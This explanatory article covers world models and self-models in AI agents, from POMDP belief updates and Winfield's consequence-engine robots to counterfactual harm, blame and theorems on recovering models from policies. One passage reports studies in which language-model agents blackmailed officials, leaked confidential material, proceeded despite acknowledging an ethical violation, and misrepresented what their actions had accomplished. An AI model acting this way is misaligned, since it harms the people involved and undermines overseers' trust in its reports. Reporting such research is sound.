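# Why it is hard to build an AI agent's model of the world and of itself

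## What a world model and a self-model are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot or a program that books travel through a web browser. Some agents only react, while others predict what each available action would lead to and compare the predictions before they act. An agent that predicts needs a world model, a representation of its surroundings that it can use to predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. It also needs a self-model, a representation of its own body, abilities, limits and likely behaviour, because the same action can have different results for a strong machine and a weak one. Together, the two make up the agent's internal model.

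A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option does some wrong or harm. Some researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines might act morally, think a machine needs both a world model and a self-model to handle one.

### Deciding with partial information

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to an office at the end of a corridor, and the office door may be locked. The robot's camera can make out an indicator on the lock, though not reliably. There is another entrance, a long way round. Computer scientists describe such a situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried over from operations research into AI. Two lines hold most of it:

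s(t+1) ~ p(· | s(t), a(t))

o(t) ~ p(· | s(t))

Here t is the time step, s the state, a the action and o the observation from the sensors. The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from", p is a probability distribution, the dot stands for the value drawn, and the bar means "given". The next state depends on the current state and action in the first line, and the observation depends on the current state in the second.

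| Term | Meaning | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| State, s(t) | The facts about the situation that matter for what happens next | Whether the door is locked, where the robot stands, how much charge it has left |
| Observation, o(t) | What the sensors deliver, usually only part of the state | A camera reading of "locked" or "unlocked", possibly wrong |
| Action, a(t) | What the agent does at one step | Push the door, look again, signal the building's control system to unlock it, go round |
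| History, h(t) | All observations and actions so far | Two readings and one failed push |
| Belief state, b(t) | The agent's probabilities over the states it might be in | 75% unlocked, 25% locked |
| Policy, π | The rule, written or learned, that turns what the agent knows into an action | Push if "unlocked" is at least 90% likely, otherwise look again |
| Dynamics model | The part of the world model that gives the probable next state for a given state and action | A push opens an unlocked door and leaves a locked one shut |

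Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a lock re-engages one minute after each use, the state must also include the time since the last use.

The p in these two lines is a fact about the world. The agent has at best an approximation of it, written p_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The agent produces a rollout, a simulated course of action, by applying its dynamics model repeatedly, each time to the last prediction. A separate reward function ranks the outcomes by assigning a number to each action in each state, such as a high number for delivering a parcel and a low one for breaking a door.

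A robot updates its belief state with simple arithmetic. This example takes its probabilities from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics lesson about whether a door is open or closed, and applies them to whether a door is locked. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in "locked" and 0.5 in "unlocked". Its camera reads "unlocked" 60% of the time when the door is unlocked and 20% of the time when it is locked. Suppose the camera now reads "unlocked". The robot multiplies each belief by the probability of that reading, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for unlocked and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for locked. It then divides both by their sum, 0.40, to get 0.75 and 0.25. Next the robot signals the control system, which unlocks a locked door 80% of the time and leaves an unlocked one alone. Before any new reading arrives, the dynamics model raises the belief in "unlocked" to 0.75 + 0.8 ×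 0.25 = 0.95. A second reading of "unlocked" raises it to about 0.98.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent in general needs to store more than the most likely state, although storing only that state would take less computation. A lost agent may do best to read a map or ask for directions, and it can weigh such actions properly only if it tracks how unsure it is. A second look at the lock may be worth the time when the probability is 0.75, but probably not when it is 0.98. If the agent computes its belief state correctly, it doesn't also need the full history. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore divide the agent into a state estimator, which keeps the belief up to date, and a policy, which picks actions based on that belief.

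### From Craik's small-scale model to control engineering

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik hypothesized that thought works by modelling. In his account, a thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the outside world. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies to closely reproduce the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Craik considered the machine a model because it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration. He added that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it models.

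Kenneth Craik argued that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. His description includes both a world model, which represents external reality, and a self-model, which represents the organism's own possible actions.

*Matter, Mind and Models*, a 1965 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, defines a model by its use, whereas Craik defined it by how it works. An object A* is a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A. How good a model is therefore depends on the questions it is used to answer. The delivery robot's designers can use a floor plan to work out whether the robot can reach the office, but not to learn anything about the lock.

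Minsky then applied the definition to a man, M, who answers questions about the world with the help of a mechanism inside him, W*. Since the man is part of the world, W* can contain a model of him, M*. He uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To answer broad questions about what kind of thing he is, he needs another model, M**, which describes M*. For the robot, M* would hold its width and its charge, and M** might hold the fact that its record of the charge tends to be too high. Minsky did not expect anyone to find these models as separate physical parts in a brain or a machine. Some knowledge is always used in the coding and decoding as well.

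Control engineering also uses internal models, but they cover less. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes them as typically a set of equations for the "plant", the machine under control, with the surroundings included only as certain disturbances. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes a controlled system as s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t)), where w is noise. A controller for the delivery robot's wheels would relate motor voltage to speed and treat a slope or a wrinkle in the carpet as part of w. Its model would not include the door, so it could hold the speed perfectly and still drive the robot into the door. Winfield proposed simulating the machine and its surroundings together.

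### Four ways to come by a model

Engineers can write the model by hand. The simulator in Winfield's design contains a world model (terrain, walls, holes and moving objects or people) and a robot model (the robot's sensors and motors). A copy of the real robot's controller drives the simulated robot. Winfield calls this a consequence engine, because the robot can run each possible action in it before taking one. For the delivery robot, an engineer would write a variable for the lock and a rule for what a push does to it. People can read and correct such a model, but it contains only what its writers thought of. Its idealised sensors and motors also differ from real ones, which is one source of what roboticists call the reality gap.

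A learned latent model is a neural network trained on data. One part, the encoder, compresses the history into a list of numbers z(t), the latent state, and another part predicts z(t+1) from z(t) and a(t). *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the name to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a module called the world model learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that such a network generated. Later examples include the Dreamer agents and DeepMind's MuZero, which predicts only the quantities that planning needs.

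Zhu warns against mistaking z for s. The network computes z from what the agent has seen and done, and z need not correspond one to one with s, the actual state of the environment. The condition of the lock might be spread over dozens of the numbers in z, or be missing from them. Accurate prediction of the next latent state doesn't guarantee that z contains the information the agent needs. If an encoder turns every history into the same constant, the next latent state is perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions.

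Generative video models predict the next frames from the frames so far: p_θ(o(t+1) | o(0), …, o(t)). Zidan and colleagues credit OpenAI's Sora with introducing large-scale video generation as a form of world simulation, and with starting a dispute over whether such systems are world models. The formula doesn't include an action, so, as Zhu points out, the model averages over whatever the people in its training footage did. If it learned about office doors from footage of employees, most of whom had keys, it would probably show the door opening. To be useful to the delivery robot, it must also take the action as an input, p_θ(o(t+1) | h(t), a(t)), but footage seldom comes with a record of actions. DeepMind's Genie partly solves this by inferring a set of actions from unlabelled video, though somebody still has to connect those to real motor commands.

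The last kind has no separate component that anyone could point to. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Much of that text describes actions and what came of them, so the training may leave the system with an implicit world model. Zhu makes the connection exact. Write out an agent's experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and the probability of the next action and the observation after it splits into two factors:

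p(a(t), o(t+1) | h(t)) = π(a(t) | h(t)) × p(o(t+1) | h(t), a(t))

The first factor is a policy and the second is a dynamics model, and a system that learns to continue such sequences learns both. Some evidence supports this. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, had developed representations of the game world. Zhu cautions that a system that produces plausible continuations may still make wrong predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

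A policy can contain knowledge of the world in the same tacit way. If the delivery robot was trained to copy human operators, it might turn back at every red indicator, and in that sense it would have learned something about locks. But this policy outputs only actions, so its designers could not use it to predict what would happen if the robot pushed anyway.

### One name for all of them

Researchers use "world model" for all four. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six different things called world models, including future-video predictors and engines that produce synthetic training data. Because of this confusion, papers can report strong progress and still not be comparable, as Chu, Zhang and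 colleagues (2026) complain in *Agentic World Modeling*. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task.

Zhu's October 2026 introduction defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation "that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state, or dynamics" in support of understanding, prediction or decision-making. Taken literally, this definition excludes Winfield's simulator, which nobody trained, and includes a video model that does not represent actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) more strictly requires a predictive model of how a robot and its environment evolve under actions, which rules out systems that merely generate plausible video. The stricter definition is the relevant one for an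 agent that chooses actions by their consequences, because the agent must be able to use the model to predict what would happen if it took a given action. This applies whether engineers wrote the model or a network learned it.

### The self in the model

The two lines of the standard formulation have no separate place for a self-model. The state s includes the robot's position and charge along with the lock. The strength of the robot's arm is implicit in p(· | s(t), a(t)), which gives the result of a push without separating the arm's contribution from the door's. This is harmless while the body stays the same, which Zhu assumes for simplicity. For agents that may have different bodies, he suggests adding a variable that would affect the possible observations, the possible actions and the dynamics. The separation starts to matter when the arm or the door changes. A push may fail because the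 arm's motor is worn or because the door has a stiff new hinge. If the robot has only a single merged model, the failure gives it little indication of whether to revise its assumptions about the arm or about the door.

A self-model also has to cover behaviour. Any rollout longer than one step must include the agent's later actions. The agent's policy determines those actions, which is why Winfield put a copy of the controller inside the simulator. Minsky thought that advanced problem-solving depends on planning, and that a planning machine must be able to represent its own goals and resources. He saw no paradox in a machine that contains a model of itself, because the inner model can be much simpler than the machine.

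Having a self-model does not imply consciousness. A file with a robot's width, top speed and remaining charge is a small self-model if the robot uses it to predict what it can do. Winfield wrote of "self-aware" robots, but he meant a functional property. He argued that the internal model accounts for the "self", while "awareness" is a harder claim that would have to rest on how the robot behaves in situations it was not prepared for. Minsky expected intelligent machines to hold stubborn convictions about mind and free will, as people do, but he thought these would be evidence only of what the machine's model of itself contains.

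## Why handling a moral dilemma is thought to require both models

Suppose the delivery robot's parcel is an adrenaline injector, and the person waiting in the office is having a severe allergic reaction. The door is unlocked this time, but the camera shows a cleaner on a stepladder close behind it. If the robot pushes the door, the cleaner may fall. If it goes round to the other entrance, or waits for the cleaner to climb down, the injector may arrive too late. Every option puts somebody at risk, so the robot faces a moral dilemma.

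To weigh the options, the robot has to use a world model to estimate how likely the door is to hit the ladder, how badly a fall would hurt the cleaner and how long the patient can wait. It also needs a self-model to work out how gently its arm can push, how fast it can drive and whether its battery will last the detour. A robot that can make the detour in one minute should probably do so to avoid putting the cleaner at risk, but one that needs ten minutes may have to push the door.

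### The argument in steps

The full argument for needing both models runs as follows:

1. An agent that handles a moral dilemma has to compare the harms its options would do.
2. At the moment of choice, those harms lie in the future.
3. The agent therefore has to predict what each option would lead to.
4. Predicting the effects of an action on people and things takes a world model.
5. The agent's own body, abilities and later behaviour determine which options it has and partly determine their results, so it also needs a self-model.

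Alan Winfield, who designed the consequence engine and later tested it on real robots, comes closest to defending the whole argument. Other writers on machine ethics make parts of it.

In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) sorted machines into four kinds. Ethical-impact agents are technologies whose use has ethical consequences, such as software that affects privacy. Implicit ethical agents, such as autopilots and cash machines, have internal constraints that keep them safe and reliable. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and reason about them, so they can reach judgments in complex situations where people may have little chance to step in. The fourth kind, full ethical agents, includes adult humans. The argument that a moral dilemma requires both models concerns explicit agents. An autopilot's designers did the reasoning about hazards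 and gave the machine only the resulting limits.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) compared machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A delivery robot that scored high on both would have to notice without help that the cleaner was at risk. Drew McDermott, in *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI* (2008), distinguished reasoning about ethics from making ethical decisions. He held that a decision-maker has to know what an ethical conflict is, which he took to be a clash between its own interests and what ethics prescribes. If he was right, the robot's model of itself would have to include its interests as well as its battery level. But artificial agents may not have selfish inclinations, and a robot without them would still have to choose between the cleaner and the patient.

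### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Statistics about outcomes are not always enough to compare harms. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so an agent that looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

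Richens and colleagues start from a widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives the value of each variable from its direct causes and a random term. The random term stands for everything about a particular patient that the other variables leave out. If one holds it fixed and changes the action, the equations give what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. The harm of an action is then:

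h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over every y*

Here a is the action, x is the context (such as the patient's medical history) and y is the outcome. ā is a default action used for comparison (here, no treatment), and y* is an outcome that might have followed from it. U is the patient's utility, which in this example is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The maximum removes cases where the patient would have been no better off under the default.

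Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The same arithmetic gives the benefit, the share of patients who survive because of the treatment.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recovery rate minus harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

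Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in the recovery rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make an agent averse to harm, they subtract λ × h from the utility, where designers choose the number λ. The last row of the table uses λ = 1, which is enough to separate the treatments.

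The figure of 0.1 can't be calculated from the recovery rates alone. It also depends on the assumption that treatment 2 kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered without it. If it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, the harm would be 0, and if it killed only patients who were going to recover, the harm would be 0.2. The recovery rate is 80% in all three cases, so no trial could distinguish them by counting survivors. Distinguishing them requires a model of how the treatment works, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

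In a second example, an investor, Alice, has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and it shrinks or cancels the investment unless the penalty is tiny. It cannot distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

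Richens and colleagues prove that trainers cannot always avoid the need for a causal model by building the preference into the reward, for instance by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. For any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes under which the best policy for that objective does needless harm, even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof needs only mild conditions, chiefly that the person's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the agent's action. It does not show how often an agent would meet such a change.

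The default action is a weak point in the definition. For a medicine the default is a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it is standard practice, but the delivery robot has no obvious default. If its designers choose standing still, then standing still can never count as harm, however ill the patient becomes, because the formula compares the action with itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) compares the person's utility with a default level instead of using a default action. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Both definitions require a causal model.

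### Blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat blame in a similar way. Their agent has a probability distribution over causal models, since it may be unsure how the world works, and a utility function. To find the blame for an outcome φ, they compare the action a with an alternative a′:

δ = max{0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)}

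blame = δ × (N − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}) / N

The first line measures how much more likely the action makes the outcome. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more. Here c is the cost, and N is a number larger than the cost of any action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives.

In one case, six people die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent that does nothing bears no blame for the five, whose deaths it could not affect. Its blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost to the agent, and 0.4 if the cost is half of N.

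The causal equations and their probabilities are a world model. The list of possible actions and their costs describes the agent, so the calculation needs a self-model too. A delivery robot that overestimates the cost of the detour would assign itself too little blame for pushing instead of going round.

An agent can't always escape blame by having a poor model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. They would calculate his blame from the probabilities he should have had. Blame also depends on predictions about other people. If each member of a fishing fleet has good reason to think that the rest will overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the stock, since holding back would hardly have helped, but the fleet as a whole has a degree of blame close to 1.

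Their definition of intention also depends on the model. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently if its action had not affected that outcome. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. A person who diverts it does not intend the man's death, because they would have diverted it even if the man were going to survive. Now suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley. If the causal model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the person intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, the person intends the death too. The designer's choice of variables can therefore change the moral verdict even when the facts are the same.

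These definitions support the argument only for someone who accepts them. Anyone who defines harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened needs a way to work that out. But opponents can reply that a moral agent does not have to weigh harms at all.

### Rules that need no forecast

Suppose the delivery robot's designers give it two rules, "never push a door with a person behind it" and "take medicine by the shortest permitted route", and rank the first above the second. The robot goes round, settling the dilemma without predicting anything. Such a robot is close to what Moor called an implicit ethical agent. Its designers thought about falling cleaners in advance and wrote their conclusion into the rules.

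The robot still has to recognise when a rule applies. If the camera shows only a shoe on a rung, the robot has to estimate how likely it is that someone is there. For this it needs a belief state about the present, but no prediction of the future. To apply a rule about effects, such as "do not endanger anyone", it also needs some forecast of what its push would do. Designers can translate a principle of duty into a test that a plan must pass, such as "the robot has no good reason to think that this push will hurt anyone". Whether the plan passes then depends on facts about the cleaner, the ladder and the door.

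The doctrine of double effect also depends on such facts. It permits an action with bad effects if the agent intends only the good effects, the bad effects are not a means to the good ones, and the good outweighs the bad. To apply it, the robot must work out whether the cleaner's fall would be a means to reaching the patient or a side effect, which is a question about causes.

An act can also be wrong because of something that has already happened. If the building manager promised the cleaner that no robot would use the door that morning, pushing the door would break the promise even if nobody fell. To recognize this, the robot needs a record of the past more than a prediction.

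Rules therefore weaken the claim that every agent must forecast harms to settle a dilemma, because the designers do much of the forecasting in advance. But the rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw. For example, if the other entrance is on fire, a robot following the ranked rules will still go round to it.

### Written dilemmas and real choices

Language models are another apparent exception. They answer written moral dilemmas fluently without a separate simulator, but the text of a dilemma contains most of what an agent would otherwise have to find out. The usual trolley story specifies that there are five people on one track and one on the other, that the lever works, that the person beside it can pull it, and what each choice leads to. The reader starts with the state, the available actions and their outcomes, and only has to compare them. The delivery robot would have to work all of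 this out from a camera, a map and a record of its own abilities.

Models that answer questions well do not reliably act well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models from several developers ran as agents in a fictional company, where they could send emails without supervision and read sensitive information. In some cases, models from every developer acted maliciously, such as by blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors. The same models do well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment, and they misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

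Other researchers have tried to measure the gap directly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model judges to be right for a third person with what it does when it is the agent in a matching scenario, where the software logs a definite action. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) puts the same dilemma to a model as "Is it right to report?" and as "Do you report?", and also asks what people would do. Comparing the answers can expose inconsistencies, but the answer to "Do you report?" is still a stated intention rather than an act. In the study described in Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, leading models reported feeling conflicted over hard tradeoffs and then chose decisively, but they too were choosing between written options rather than acting.

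People show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews psychological studies in which real moral decisions often differed strongly from answers about hypothetical ones. The difference was larger when the hypothetical problem came with less context. University classes on the ethics of eating meat reduce how much meat students eat, but people's opinions about it correlate only weakly with their diets. Several studies also suggest that professional ethicists behave no better than other people.

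A system whose actions contradict its judgments may still have a world model. An agent that blackmails an official, for example, has presumably predicted how the official will respond to a threat. *Principled Under Pressure* notes reports of models that acknowledged an ethical violation in their own reasoning and went ahead with it. It suggests that a model forms a broad grasp of morality during pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of text, but that its decision to refuse depends on a control added in later training, which draws on only a narrow part of that grasp. An agent in such a case could foresee the harm and did it anyway, so even if handling a dilemma requires both models, having them isn't enough.

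Some of the failures seem to come from faulty models. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports a pattern of agents misrepresenting whom they served, what others knew and what their own actions had accomplished. The first two are mistakes about the agent's surroundings, and the last is about the agent itself. A written dilemma would have given the agent all of these facts.

### Acting without a model

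The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the need for internal models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his proposal in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) as the view that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action. A delivery robot built this way would stop when something came close and turn when its way was blocked, without storing a map or a forecast. Richens and colleagues grant that later systems largely support his view, since agents with no explicit model can handle a wide range of tasks. They add that such agents may have learned implicit models, and that evidence for this is growing.

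Brooks's slogan fits a moral dilemma poorly. A robot can see where the cleaner is now by looking again, but to learn from the world what a push would do, it has to push. If the harm is irreversible, that is too late, so the robot would need either stored knowledge of what pushes do or a designer's rule that makes this knowledge unnecessary.

The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, is well known as a proof that anything capable of controlling a system must in some sense be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment, meaning how unpredictable the results are, must have a deterministic policy. The policy counts as the "model" because it assigns an action to each state. But it may assign the same action to every state, a problem that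 John Wentworth also discussed in 2021. For example, if one button brings a machine to rest from any condition, a regulator that always presses the button controls the machine perfectly, but nobody could learn anything from the regulator about how the machine works.

### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues set out to prove a stronger result, a theorem about agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, or a choice among several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

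An agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to an ideal agent. If the best possible chance is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 81% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

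It assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent sees the complete state and follows a deterministic policy. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other state. This condition is standard in the mathematics, but it excludes many moral dilemmas, because no sequence of actions leads from a state where the patient is dead to one where the patient is alive.

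Given all this, the agent's policy determines an approximate model P̂ of the true transition probabilities P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the first section's example, a signal unlocks a locked door with probability 0.8. If the agent is competent up to depth 11 with δ = 0.1, the error in estimating this probability is at most 0.19. With the same δ at depth 101, it is at most 0.06. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so up to depth 1,001, the error is also at most 0.06. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned a great deal about its world, even if it often fails.

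The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a push injures someone with probability 0.001, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times that probability. An agent could therefore treat the injury as impossible and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues point out that competent agents need not learn low-probability transitions. This hardly matters for many tasks, but moral decisions often depend on rare and serious harms.

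In the proof, an investigator has the agent choose between bets. Suppose the investigator wants to know how often the signal unlocks the door, and the door locks itself again after each attempt. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can signal the locked door ten times and have it unlock at most r times, or have it unlock more than r times. Each alternative begins with a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.8, the chance of more than seven successes is about 68%, so for r = 7 an ideal agent bets on "more". For r = 8, the chance of at most eight successes is about 62%, so the agent switches. From the switch at r = 8, the investigator can infer that the probability is close to 0.8. The investigator only has to query the policy, without watching ten real attempts or looking inside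 the agent. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the investigator recovers a complete dynamics model.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour, and each failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not formally apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict form of the competence condition, at least in small worlds.

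The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve at the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from even an ideal myopic agent's policy. A delivery robot that only ever had to choose between holding still and pushing could in principle choose well without a model in their sense. The theorem also has little bearing on specialists, since it assumes competence across a wide range of goals.

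The main limitation for the argument about dilemmas is that the procedure recovers only a dynamics model. The two medical treatments lead to recovery with the same probability, so a dynamics model that tracked only recovery and death would represent them identically. An agent could have a perfect model of this kind and still be unable to tell which treatment does harm. Richens and colleagues write that world models can support counterfactual reasoning only with further assumptions about structure. The recovered model also merges the agent's body with its surroundings, so the theorem is evidence that a broadly capable agent needs a world model but provides no separate support for a self-model. The theorem also does not show whether the agent uses the information to plan, which requires tests of the system's internals.

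### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that act partly at random. An investigator then looks at which first action the agent prefers, not which one it takes. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. For goals of depth 2n + 1 the error is at most:

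√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the signal that works with probability 0.8, this comes to about 0.07 when n = 100 and δ = 0.1, and about 0.11 when δ = 0.45. Acting at random makes the recovered model less precise, but the agent still has to learn about its environment.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof used goals with a huge number of alternative sequences, such as every order in which eight successes can occur in ten attempts. He gives the agent only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. With the same signal, an ideal agent would rather bet on seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) than on a single failure (0.20), but it would choose the single failure over eight successes in a row (0.17). Those two choices place the true probability of success between 0.79 and 0.82. The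 error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

The second extension covers partial observability, the normal condition of a robot with a camera. Cifuentes proved that the same error bound holds, a result he called somewhat counterintuitive. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof don't require skilful movement. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the locked door and send the signal, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Its only real decision is the bet at the start, for which it has to know the odds. Cifuentes expects that a time penalty might make the theorem false.

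The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of true states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result can fail. In a world where every state looks the same, the best policy for a goal about observations doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Cifuentes leaves open how much an investigator could recover in less extreme cases. If the delivery robot's designers trained it to keep its camera from showing anyone lying on the floor, it could become very good at that without learning anything about people who fell behind a closed door.

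## A robot that simulated itself and two others in danger

The theorems concern models that an investigator could recover from an agent's choices. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead gave a robot a model they had written themselves and could inspect at any time. The robot simulated its own possible actions and the movements of another robot, which stood in for a person, to predict whether either robot would fall into a hole. It could then block the other robot's path to keep it from falling in. When the experimenters put two stand-ins in danger at once, the robot often saved neither.

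### How the consequence engine works

All the robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60 cm square of solid floor that the software treated as a hole. Robot A (for Asimov, the science-fiction writer) had the consequence engine. Robot H (for human) had neither the engine nor any way to detect the hole. It drove straight ahead and turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected at close range.

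Twice a second, the system went through these steps:

1. A tracker measured where each robot was and which way it was heading.
2. The engine set its world model to match. This contained the arena, the hole and robot H, which the engine assumed would carry on in a straight line at its current speed.
3. The engine placed the robot model, a simulated copy of A with the same controller, at A's position.
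4. It simulated one possible action for ten seconds, reset everything and went on to the next action until it had tried them all.
5. An evaluator turned each result into danger scores for A and for H.
6. A separate layer of logic applied an ethical rule to the scores.
7. A's ordinary controller selected an action, using the weights that came out of the rule.

The engine runs alongside the controller, and A could drive around without it. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield describes the engine as a governor that rules out actions. "Popperian" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for creatures that can discard a bad action before trying it, unlike his "Skinnerian" creatures, which learn only by trying things out.

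### The rule and the danger scores

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with a simple case. A robot and a human are heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The evaluator scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |
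| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it returns the action or actions that are least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot must take the action that scores 4, which is to go ahead right and collide. This puts the robot at a danger of 4, although it would have been perfectly safe turning left or standing still.

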